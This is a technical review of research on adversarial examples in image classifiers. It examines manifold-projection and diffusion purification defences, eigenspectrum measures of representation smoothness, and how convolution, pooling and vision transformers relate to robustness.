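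When the attacker knew which autoencoder MagNet used, accuracy without the rejection step fell to about 0%. But when Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders and attacked one, accuracy with any of the other seven stayed above 90%. If all eight had returned an attacked image to the same point on the manifold, the classifier would have made the same error each time, so most of these errors must have depended on the particular autoencoder attacked. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

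Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, fooled MagNet on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images without knowing its autoencoders' weights. The average L2 length of the attack rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 had to be about six times as long as unrestricted ones. If MagNet had confined the attacker to a similar manifold, attacks should have had to be much longer. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) also reports that MagNet was less effective against EAD, even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

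The same researchers also examined APE-GAN, a network trained to turn attacked images back into natural ones. The attacked images were on average 4.3 from the originals, but the "restored" images were 5.8 away, and faint lines that the attack had drawn became more pronounced. Projecting an image onto a flat surface that contains the original can never move it farther from the original, but here the attack had fooled the network that was doing the projecting.

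### Generative models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, treated the set of images the generator can produce as the manifold. Their defence searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to the input, then gives that image to the classifier. The search runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points.

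For one MNIST classifier, the defence raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 14.1% to 98.9%, close to the classifier's 99.7% on unaltered digits. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 10.2% to 87.9%. But when Samangouei and colleagues let the search run too long, accuracy under attack fell, because the closer match retained some of the adversarial noise. Some of the defence's success evidently came from copying the input imprecisely, which fits poorly with the off-manifold explanation, since that implies a more exact projection should work better.

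*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested whether an exact projection would prevent the errors. For MNIST digits, the researchers found misclassified images among the generator's outputs, at an average distance of about 2.1 from the originals, compared with 1.45 for ordinary adversarial examples. An exact projection would leave these images unchanged, so they would still be misclassified. The real Defense-GAN often classified them correctly, but only because its imperfect search altered them. A different attack reduced its accuracy to 55%. The same paper also reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence with another kind of generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

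In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) later lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, or 5% with its original settings. Their L2 budget was about 4.0, which is large for MNIST. Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks changed images by slightly less on average, yet could turn a 7 into a 9, so some of the successful attacks on Defense-GAN may also have changed what the digit looked like. The errors at a distance of 2.1 are better evidence that the classifier itself fails on the generator's manifold, although a generator can also produce images that are not proper digits.

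Jalal and colleagues concluded that the classifier should learn to handle on-manifold errors. They searched for pairs of latent codes that produced nearly identical images that the classifier labeled differently, and trained it to give both images the same label. They combined this with ordinary adversarial training on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD, budget 1.5 | Accuracy under PGD, budget 2.5 |
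|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (method of Mądry and colleagues) | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Adversarial training plus on-manifold pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The gain is large, but its cause is unclear. Each training cycle had only one gradient step on a batch of 50 pairs, with a weight of 0.01, followed by five passes of ordinary adversarial training, and the network went through about ten cycles. The researchers suggest that these few steps pushed the network out of one solution and let adversarial training find a better one. If so, the gain came from disturbing the network rather than from correcting its errors on the manifold. Accuracy also fell by only one point when the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, which is unusual. The table covers only PGD, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

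### Diffusion models

GANs often fail to reproduce the full variety of their training images, and diffusion models do better. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the attacked image x with random noise z,

√α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

and then has a diffusion model remove the noise. The lower α is, the more noise the mixture contains. Too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture.

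"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise is added. But the theorem holds for any two sets of images, so photographs of cats and dogs grow more alike too. It therefore does not guarantee that noise removes the adversarial change before it removes the features that identify the animal. A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one, but this limit is never smaller than the distance between the attacked image and the clean one. DiffPure also draws a random plausible image near the input instead of finding the nearest one, so it is not strictly a projection.

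Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. Against types of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not seen in training, the advantage was up to 36 points.

Stronger tests removed much of this advantage. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) re-examined three such defences on CIFAR-10 with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. ADP and GDMP are two other methods that purify images similarly.

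| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier evaluation | Accuracy under the stronger evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

DiffPure is therefore about as robust as the network of Mądry and colleagues, which scores 44.04% on RobustBench, and far less robust than the best entry there, though RobustBench uses a different set of attacks. But DiffPure's classifiers have had no adversarial training. The earlier projection methods all kept far less accuracy on natural photographs against attacks adapted to the defence.

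Among the projection experiments, this result best supports the off-manifold explanation, but returning images to the manifold may not be its only cause. Nie and colleagues found that the random noise in both stages was important for robustness. Noise can improve robustness without returning images to the manifold, as in randomised smoothing. A control like the shuffled JPEG correction would help separate the two effects.

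Researchers disagree about how purification compares with adversarial training. *DBLP* (2025), which presents a faster diffusion defence with access to the classifier it protects, reports only limited gains for variants of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, but substantially higher robust accuracy for purification than for adversarial training on ImageNet. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion defence on a small part of ImageNet and reduced its accuracy to 28.1% on average and 21.9% at worst. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison kept 62.12% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The two results may not be comparable, because another attack on the same defence in *Keep It Real* used 8/255.

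Two papers from 2026 propose new diffusion defences and test them more strictly than was usual in 2022. *NADD* (2026) warns that the method Nie and colleagues used to compute gradients can overstate robust accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses separate attacks when it compares its defence with other purification methods and with adversarial training.

### Projection inside the network

A defence can also project a network's internal features instead of the input. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Defense*, did this for BERT, a language model, on text classification, so their results are only indirect evidence about images. They collected the features that BERT passes to its final linear classifier, for clean sentences and attacked versions of them, and measured how many directions the features occupied.

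The clean features occupied only a few directions, and so did the perturbations (the differences between clean and attacked features). The features of the attacked sentences, which combine the two, were spread over more directions. This would not have happened if the clean features and the perturbations had shared the same few directions. Zheng and colleagues therefore concluded that the two subspaces barely overlap, and that projecting onto the clean one should remove most of the perturbation.

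Their full defence learns the clean subspace during adversarial training. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, reduced accuracy on film reviews from 92.1% to 5.3%. With the defence, accuracy under attack was 78.6%, compared with 34.7% when they left out the projection. The gains were smaller on other tasks, and a rival method did better at recognising paraphrased questions, with 47.2% against 34.1%.

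The projection reduced the effect of attacks but did not eliminate it. This is expected from the geometry, because the classifier can only tell positive reviews from negative ones if the clean subspace contains the directions that separate them. When an attack moves a positive review's features to where negative reviews normally lie, the features stay inside that subspace, so projection does not change them.

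## How smooth hidden representations relate to attacks: Jiang, Zhou and Huang

Zheng and colleagues described BERT's features by the number of directions they occupy. A fuller description also includes how much the features vary along each direction. In a layer with N units, the response to one image is a point in N-dimensional space, and the responses to many images form a cloud of points. When the images lie on a data manifold and the layer responds to them smoothly, the cloud lies on its own manifold. If the layer responds very differently to nearly identical images, this second manifold is crumpled.

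In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) asked whether networks with a smoother manifold of responses better resist noise and attacks. Their measure of smoothness comes from neuroscience.

### The eigenspectrum of a layer

Applied to a layer's responses, PCA gives orthogonal directions and the variance along each, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N. These variances are the eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix, and in descending order they form the layer's eigenspectrum. In many networks and brain areas they roughly follow a power law,

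λₙ ∝ n^(−α),

which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. A large exponent α means that a few directions hold most of the variance.

The eigenvalues also give a dimension for the whole cloud:

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²).

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals m. The next table shows D for a layer of 200 units whose variances follow a power law exactly.

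| Exponent α | Dimension D | Share of variance in the first ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 123 | 19% |
| 1 | 21 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 81% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 95% |

### Why slow decay makes responses rough

The link between the exponent and smoothness comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 photographs, and found that the n-th variance fell approximately as 1/n. The spectrum of natural images also follows a power law, but the 1/n pattern persisted when the researchers removed that power law from the images, so the pattern was not simply a result of the images' spectrum.

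They also proved that responses to a d-dimensional set of images can be smooth only if the variances fall faster than n^(−α) with

α = 1 + 2/d.

To see where this comes from, suppose the images form a circle, so d = 1 and one angle describes each image. We can split the responses into waves around the circle. A wave with k cycles is k times as steep as a wave of the same height with one cycle, so if its variance is k^(−α), it adds about k^(2−α) to the average squared slope. At α = 1, the first 100 waves add 5,050 and the first 1,000 add 500,500, so fine waves dominate and a tiny change of angle can alter the response greatly. At α = 4, the totals are 1.63 and 1.64. The sum over all waves is finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/d when d = 1.

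A surface with more dimensions can have many more waves of each steepness. The number of waves with up to k cycles grows as k^d, so the n-th wave has about n^(1/d) cycles. The squared slopes then add up to a finite total only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. For large d, this threshold is close to 1, near the exponent measured in the mice. Stringer and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the visual cortex encodes as much detail as it can while keeping its representation smooth.

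Pospisil and Pillow later found, in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2024), that the original method of separating signal from noise underestimates the exponent. In their reanalysis, the variances fall slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than 1/n, and the first ten directions hold about 30% of the variance. The mouse code would then be safely within the limit of smoothness rather than at it. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the two-part power law.

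The theorem has two limits when applied to artificial networks. First, it concerns infinitely many units, whereas a finite ReLU network always has a finite slope, so a low exponent can suggest that the network's responses are steep but cannot prove that they are discontinuous. Second, fast decay of the eigenspectrum is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee it, because the spectrum depends on the set of responses and not on which image produced each one. If a network swapped its responses to a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8, the spectrum would stay the same, but each picture's response would now be far from those of neighbouring pictures.

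### A network trained layer by layer

Jiang and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on the 60,000 MNIST training digits. Most experiments used eight layers of 200 units. Each layer had its own classifier, with ten outputs and fixed random weights. They trained each layer's incoming weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss of that layer's classifier, without any error signal from later layers. Backpropagation, the usual training method, instead uses the error at the final output to update every layer.

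They chose these "local errors" partly because backpropagation is biologically implausible. The method also gives every layer its own test accuracy, which they could compare with the layer's eigenspectrum.

To measure the spectrum, Jiang and colleagues recorded each layer's responses to 3,000 images and fitted a straight line to the first ten variances. The exponent was below 1 in the first layer and grew with depth, while the dimension D fell. Accuracy on unaltered digits rose from the first layer to the second and then fell very slightly. They infer that the deeper layers moved from rough to smooth coding, and that too much smoothness slightly harms accuracy. Making the layers wider than a few hundred units changed little, but networks with only 50 units per layer varied a lot between training runs.

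The exponent here describes only part of the spectrum. The first ten directions held more than 95% of the variance, and the variances dropped sharply around the tenth, which the researchers call a waterfall. A single power law across 200 units would need an exponent of about 2 to concentrate the variance this much. When they compared the measured dimensions with those predicted from α, they drew the theoretical curves for 35 or 30 directions instead of 200. At α = 1, using 35 directions lowers the predicted D from 21 to about 11. The rough agreement they report depends on this choice.

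The position of the drop probably reflects the number of classes in the task. The averages of ten classes can differ from their common mean in only nine directions, so a layer that learns to separate ten digits will tend to have about nine large variances. The fitted exponent then mostly describes how the classes are arranged, while the smoothness theorem concerns the far end of the spectrum, where the fine detail is.

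### Accuracy under Gaussian noise and FGSM

Jiang and colleagues perturbed the input to each layer separately. The first layer's input was the image, and every other layer's input was the activity of the layer before it, computed from an unaltered image. They added either Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε or an FGSM step of size ε, based on the gradient of that layer's own loss. They call the noise a black-box attack because it needs no knowledge of the network, though it doesn't search for errors as black-box attacks usually do. They raised ε from 0.1 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 and measured accuracy and the exponent of the perturbed responses.

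Under Gaussian noise, accuracy and the exponent α fell together. In the first three layers the relationship was almost exactly linear (R² above 0.99), and accuracy fell by 0.56, 0.86 and 1.04 for each unit α fell. The relationship was not linear in deeper layers, where α stayed nearly constant under stronger noise once it was above about 1. These layers also kept more of their accuracy.

FGSM did far more damage. The first few layers failed badly or completely, while the deepest kept some accuracy and a fairly high exponent. High accuracy still went with a high exponent overall, but the relationship was no longer monotonic. As ε increased, accuracy fell, but the exponent first rose to a peak while the attacks were still weak and then declined, so the highest accuracy went with an exponent slightly below the peak.

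Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, but FGSM changes the inputs that affect the loss most. In their view, the manifold formed by the attacked images must therefore include more detail, such as directions that point to the decision boundary, so the network loses a little smoothness to stay accurate. They say their study does not identify the precise mechanism of adversarial vulnerability.

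### What the exponent measures under attack

The trade-off is hard to accept as an explanation because the weights are the same at every value of ε. The network's smoothness as a function of its input therefore cannot have changed, and nothing can have been traded to maintain accuracy. Only the inputs changed, so the exponent partly measures the perturbation itself.

Suppose ten variances follow a power law with α = 1.5, falling from 1 to 0.032. If noise adds 0.1 to each, they fall from 1.1 to 0.13, and the exponent estimated from the first and last values drops to 0.92. If a perturbation adds 0.5 to only the first variance, the exponent rises to 1.68. Random noise spreads over many directions, so it tends to flatten the spectrum and lower the exponent. FGSM follows the gradient, which lies mostly in the few directions that the classifier uses, so a weak attack could well raise the exponent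 first. These effects would produce both the monotonic and the non-monotonic curve without any trade-off, though nobody seems to have checked which directions gained variance in these networks.

The linear relationship under noise also has a simpler explanation, which Jiang and colleagues partly give. Accuracy and the exponent both depend on ε. If both fall steadily as ε grows, a plot of one against the other rises, and if both fall linearly, the plot is a straight line. This would happen even if neither affected the other.

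The comparison between layers is better evidence, because the deeper layers had higher exponents before any perturbation and also withstood perturbations better. But ε had the same absolute size in every layer. The network does not rescale its sums, so if activity grows from layer to layer, the same ε is a smaller relative change in a deep layer. In addition, a real attacker changes only the image, and that change passes through the vulnerable early layers, which may magnify it before it reaches the robust ones.

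Many of the perturbations were also very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, an ε of 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Results at higher values are weak evidence about changes too small to notice. FGSM is also a weaker attack than PGD.

### Pushing the classes apart

A later paper from the same group changed the geometry of the responses deliberately. Xie, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness*, trained a hidden layer on pairs of images. If D² is the squared distance between the layer's responses to the two images, the loss for a pair from the same class is D²/2, which pulls the responses together. For a pair from different classes, the loss is roughly

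½ · max(0, d_F − D²),

which pushes the responses apart until their squared distance reaches a target, d_F. The name compares pairs from one class to bosons, particles that can share a state, and pairs from different classes to fermions, which cannot.

The network had 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs. It trained on 1,000 digits, and only the final layer learned from the classification loss. It was more accurate on new digits than the same network trained by backpropagation, and more robust without any adversarial training. As Xie and colleagues raised d_F, robustness increased sharply within a narrow range. After that, robustness to FGSM levelled off, while robustness to Gaussian noise peaked and then declined.

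In one comparison, the first three directions accounted for 74.6% of the variance after this training and 54.5% after backpropagation. Lower dimension was therefore associated with greater robustness, as in the deep layers of the 2020 networks. But the loss also increased the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class, which could protect the network regardless of changes in the spectrum. FGSM was again the only attack used.

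### Imposing a 1/n spectrum

To find out whether the spectrum itself matters, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, added a penalty that pulls a layer's variances towards 1/n from the tenth onwards. For each variance λₙ with target γₙ, the penalty is proportional to

(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1).

The first term penalizes any departure from the target, and the second adds a penalty when the variances fall too slowly. They tested the networks on MNIST with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD, a stronger test than Jiang and colleagues had used.

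The penalty made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units much more robust to both attacks, although the network had trained on no adversarial examples. It also spread out the variance, so the network needed many more directions than an ordinary one to account for 90% of it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a more concentrated spectrum were always safer. It doesn't contradict the smoothness theorem, which sets a minimum rate of decay but doesn't imply that faster decay brings any further benefit.

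The results for deeper networks were more complicated. Nassar and colleagues forced the second of three fully connected hidden layers to have a flat spectrum, the worst case according to the theory, and the network became more fragile. Restoring a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer did not undo the damage. Flattening a spectrum magnifies the directions of low variance. Magnifying those directions also made Tanay and Griffin's SVM very easy to fool, so this result fits boundary tilting as well as it fits the theory of smooth codes.

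Without the flattened layer, imposing 1/n on only the last hidden layer did not help the fully connected network, but imposing it on all three layers did. A small convolutional network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, benefited from the penalty on its last hidden layer alone, and extending the penalty to its other layers added little.

Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a direct penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. These networks were more robust to attacks than those with a 1/n spectrum, although their spectra did not follow 1/n. The gap narrowed under random noise, and the 1/n version did better among the convolutional networks. A 1/n spectrum can help, but a network can be robust without one, and the spectrum may matter more for noise than for attacks.

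### Convolutional networks on photographs

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, tested the idea on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They compared a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 with adversarially trained versions of the same designs, fitting the exponent to variances 10 to 999. The robust versions had higher exponents across the layers, as the theory predicts, but the difference was slight and the exponents were still far below 1. Fitting to variances 1 to 1,000 instead did not change which version had the higher exponent.

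Across 40 networks of different designs, the exponent predicted robustness poorly. Its correlation with accuracy under attack was 0.362, so it accounted for only about 13% of the variation in that accuracy. For each network, the researchers used the layer that best predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, and the correlation did not hold when they chose the layer by another regression method. How well a network predicted the neurons' activity correlated much more strongly with its robustness, at 0.772.

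Kong and colleagues suggest that a slowly falling spectrum reflects sensitivity to fine detail. They showed the networks patches with stripes of different widths and found that many units in ordinary networks responded most to the finest stripes. Robust networks had fewer such units, though still more than the macaques did.

The growth of the exponent with depth may not carry over to convolutional networks either. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) measured the spectrum at each depth of a ResNet autoencoder trained on ImageNet. The exponent was slightly above 1 in the early layers, close to that of natural images, then fell below 1 in the middle layers and rose again in the final ones. Part of a layer's exponent may come from its input. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), the features of networks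 with random hidden weights have almost the same spectrum as the input.

A more basic reason the exponent might predict robustness poorly is that researchers usually measure it on natural images. It therefore describes how responses vary along the data manifold, while most adversarial changes point off the manifold. In Tanay and Griffin's two-point example, tilting the boundary brings it much closer to the data but leaves the scores on the data, and therefore their variance, unchanged. Similarly, a layer could have a smooth spectrum on natural images and still respond steeply to changes that no natural image contains.

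Measuring in the space of images avoids this problem. Salvatore and colleagues applied the formula for D to the region a network assigns to each class. Among ImageNet networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of clearly lower dimension that lay farther from random noise. However, this dimension does not measure the smoothness of any hidden layer.

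## What convolution itself contributes

Fully connected networks and even linear classifiers have adversarial examples, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Unlike in a fully connected layer, each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch, and the units at all positions share the same weights. Either difference could change how a network responds to changes in directions along which natural images hardly vary.

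### Gradients before and after training

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that the fault lies in the networks rather than the images, and that the way the layers are connected hardly matters. For L∞ attacks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Changing every pixel value by up to ε raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
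2. Before training, a unit's weights are random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals from growing or fading between layers. A unit that reads all n pixel values therefore has weights of about 1/√n.
3. The gradient of that unit's output has n entries of about this size, so its L1 norm is about n × 1/√n = √n.
4. In a deep network, the gradient at a pixel is a sum over all active paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The L1 norm still grows as √n.

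The last step works because the average squared contributions of the paths match the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at the output and moves back from each unit to one of its inputs at random. It must end at some pixel, so the probabilities of ending at each of the n pixels add up to 1, however the layers are connected. The proof also requires every pixel to have the same pattern of paths to the output, which is true of convolutional layers except near the image's edges. The proof does not cover the residual connections in ResNets, which add a layer's input to its output.

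The predicted effect of an attack grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of values in the input, because the average weight shrinks as 1/√n. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the predicted effect is 7 times as large. This corrects the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the average weight stays the same size and the effect grows in proportion to n.

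The theorem applies to untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. The L1 norm still grew in proportion to √n. The networks for larger images were equally accurate but easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, and eventually removed it.

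The enlarged images also support the off-manifold argument. Each original pixel becomes a uniform block, and a network that averaged every block would be no easier to fool at 256 pixels than at 32. The extra vulnerability therefore probably comes from the network responding to differences within a block, which no image in the dataset contains. Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and this gap grew with √n. The researchers suggest that away from the training images, gradients may return to what they were like before training.

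*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that untrained convolutional networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples. The proof rotates the channel values at each position, which changes nothing on average because random filters have no preferred orientation. The rotation must be the same at every position because the filters are shared. Apart from a constant factor, the proof guarantees an adversarial example within a distance of 1/√d times the image's Euclidean norm, where d is the number of channels. In a fully connected network, d is the number of input values, so an image with 3,072 values gives a bound of about 2%. For a convolutional network that takes colour photographs, d is only three, and the bound is too large to be useful.

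### What weight sharing does to leftover weights

A fully connected first layer keeps its random starting weights in any direction orthogonal to all the training images. We can derive from the chain rule how weight sharing changes this, although the result is not a published finding.

A filter w in the first layer computes w · p for every patch p, so each training step changes w by a combination of patches from all positions in all the images, rather than of whole images. A 3 by 3 patch of colour pixels has 27 values, so w has only 27 dimensions. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain 45 million such patches, and natural patches vary in all 27 directions, though unequally. No part of w is orthogonal to all the patches, so the strict argument about leftover weights fails for this layer.

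Even with weight sharing, however, the layer can still respond to directions in which the images never vary. For example, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST digit. Unlike a fully connected layer, a convolutional filter applies the same weights to the corner as to the strokes of digits, so training does change them. But a filter that has learned to detect edges will also respond to a faint edge in the corner, where no digit has one. Later layers may or may not suppress that response. In fully connected layers at the end of the network, weights on positions where the activation is always zero still keep their random initial values.

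A weaker form of the argument still applies to the filters themselves. Natural patches vary mostly in overall brightness and very little in fine patterns such as a checkerboard of alternating pixels. When a single linear filter is trained to minimise squared error, the leftover part of its starting weights in a direction of variance v shrinks roughly as exp(−ηvt) after t steps of size η. If brightness has 10,000 times the variance of the checkerboard, 99.95% of the checkerboard leftover remains when only 1% of the brightness leftover does. The filter would then respond to checkerboards almost as it did before training, and an attacker could add a faint one anywhere in the image. As with fully connected layers, regularisation would shrink these leftovers.

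### Small filters and fine detail

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of weight sharing by training some networks on CIFAR-10 with small shared filters and others with filters of the same size but separate weights at each position. They then measured the spatial frequencies in the adversarial perturbations, which range from low (broad changes in shade) to high (fine patterns).

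Perturbations for the networks with small shared filters had more of their energy at high frequencies, especially when the networks were deeper. The effect was much weaker when the filters were not shared. Part of the explanation is that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so small filters pick up some fine detail. But the unshared filters were just as small, so size alone does not produce the effect.

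In another experiment, the researchers hid a faint signal for each class in one frequency band of both the training and test images. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a hidden signal, linear networks scored between 35% and 41%.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
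| Small unshared filters | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Shared filters as large as the image | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

Only the networks with small shared filters made much use of the finer signals. Natural images have little variance at high frequencies, so convolution seems to make faint features easier to learn. That would help tilt the boundary along low-variance directions. Leftover random weights could not explain this result, because they would not improve accuracy on new images. The effect also depends on the data, since the perturbations did not differ between designs on MNIST, where fine detail does not help.

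Convolution affects the direction of attacks, but removing it did not prevent them. PGD fooled every network, including the fully connected ones, on at least 99.7% of images. With success rates this high, the experiment cannot show which design is more robust.

### Vulnerable channels

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the filters through which an attack disrupts the network. They ran a clean image and an attacked copy through the first layer, replaced a few of the clean image's channels (the outputs of individual filters) with those of the attacked copy, and ran the rest of the network on the mixture.

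In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, replacing 3 particular channels out of 16 cut accuracy by 98 percentage points on images the network had classified correctly. Replacing most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect, and replacing any single channel lowered accuracy by at most about 19 points. In a larger network for ten ImageNet classes, replacing certain sets of 4 channels out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

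These results come from Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, at a budget of 8/255. With the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's predictions, accuracy collapsed only after almost all the channels had been replaced. Both attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds, so leaving out part of that change may well return the image to the correct side of the boundary. The ranking of channel sets by their effect on the class scores was nearly the same for all three attacks.

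Jetley and colleagues found that many images share some vulnerable directions. A few vulnerable filters would produce this result, because every image passes through the same filters. Channels whose filters had a larger L2 norm tended to be more vulnerable. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights magnify the perturbation. But large weights also magnify the ordinary image, so the network may rely more on those channels. Replacing channels with copies altered by random noise of the same size as the perturbation would help distinguish the two explanations.

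### Pooling and local measurements

Pooling may also matter. Zhao and Li (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, found it easier to exploit than convolution or activation functions, because it discards information and many different inputs produce the same pooled output. They had no shared measure for comparing their attacks with existing ones, so the finding is tentative. Discarding information also better explains why a network fails to distinguish clearly different images, which is the reverse of an adversarial example.

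The type of pooling affects robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in an untrained network, each layer that averages 2 by 2 blocks halves the length of the gradient, because averaging n values gives each a weight of 1/n, while random weights would be about 1/√n. After training on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than those with max pooling or strided convolution, which skips positions, and about equally accurate. The gain was smaller than predicted because the gradients had grown about tenfold during training.

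*Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Aghdam, Heravi and Puig, 2017) measured how convolutional networks respond to small changes to an image. The response depended on the direction of the change, and opposite changes had different effects. Distances between nearby inputs were only weakly related to the distances between their outputs. None of this is unique to convolution, since even a linear classifier responds more to changes in some directions than in others.

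Their most surprising result concerns the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move for each unit of change in the input. It was below 1 for most adversarial examples, so the output moved less than the input did. A network can therefore be fooled without magnifying the change overall, if the image is close enough to the decision boundary. However, the constant is 255 times smaller when pixel values run from 0 to 255 than when they run from 0 to 1, so the value 1 has no special meaning by itself.

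### Comparison with vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) uses attention to let each patch of an image draw on information from all the others. It still contains one convolution, because its first layer applies the same weights to every patch. Ortega Caro and colleagues found in their experiments that adversarial perturbations for these transformers had lower frequencies than those for a ResNet18. Giving each patch its own weights in the first layer lowered the frequencies further.

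According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that transformers are more robust often rested on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2021 between a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size, trained the same way. The two were indistinguishable under PGD and AutoAttack, according to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites this study for the view that transformers are not inherently more robust. Comparing networks without adversarial training reveals little under strong attacks, because AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports.

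Newer convolutional designs are nearly as robust as the best transformers. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255, as reported in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). ConvNeXt is convolutional, and Swin is a transformer that limits attention to local windows.

| Size | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.3% | 55.6% | 43.7% |
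| Base | 56.8% | 57.3% | 49.7% |
| Large | 60.1% | 62.3% | not tested |

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirmed the scores of the two large models and the base ViT, and reported that all three had the same type of training. The scores come from 1,000 images, so a gap of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The three base models have nearly the same number of weights, yet the two transformers differ by 7.6 points, while ConvNeXt and Swin differ by only 0.5. Attention therefore cannot be what decides robustness. The 2023 study credited features of modern designs, such as larger filters and fewer activation layers, but did not test them separately.

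Training can matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. In the same study, better data augmentation and other adjustments raised the small Swin model from 48.7% to 55.6%. *EasyRobust* (2025) lists scores of 35.5% and 39.2% for two small ViTs that have the same design but were trained by different people. The better ViT scored higher than a ResNet-50 (34.9%), but the ViT trained for 300 passes through the data and the ResNet for only 90.

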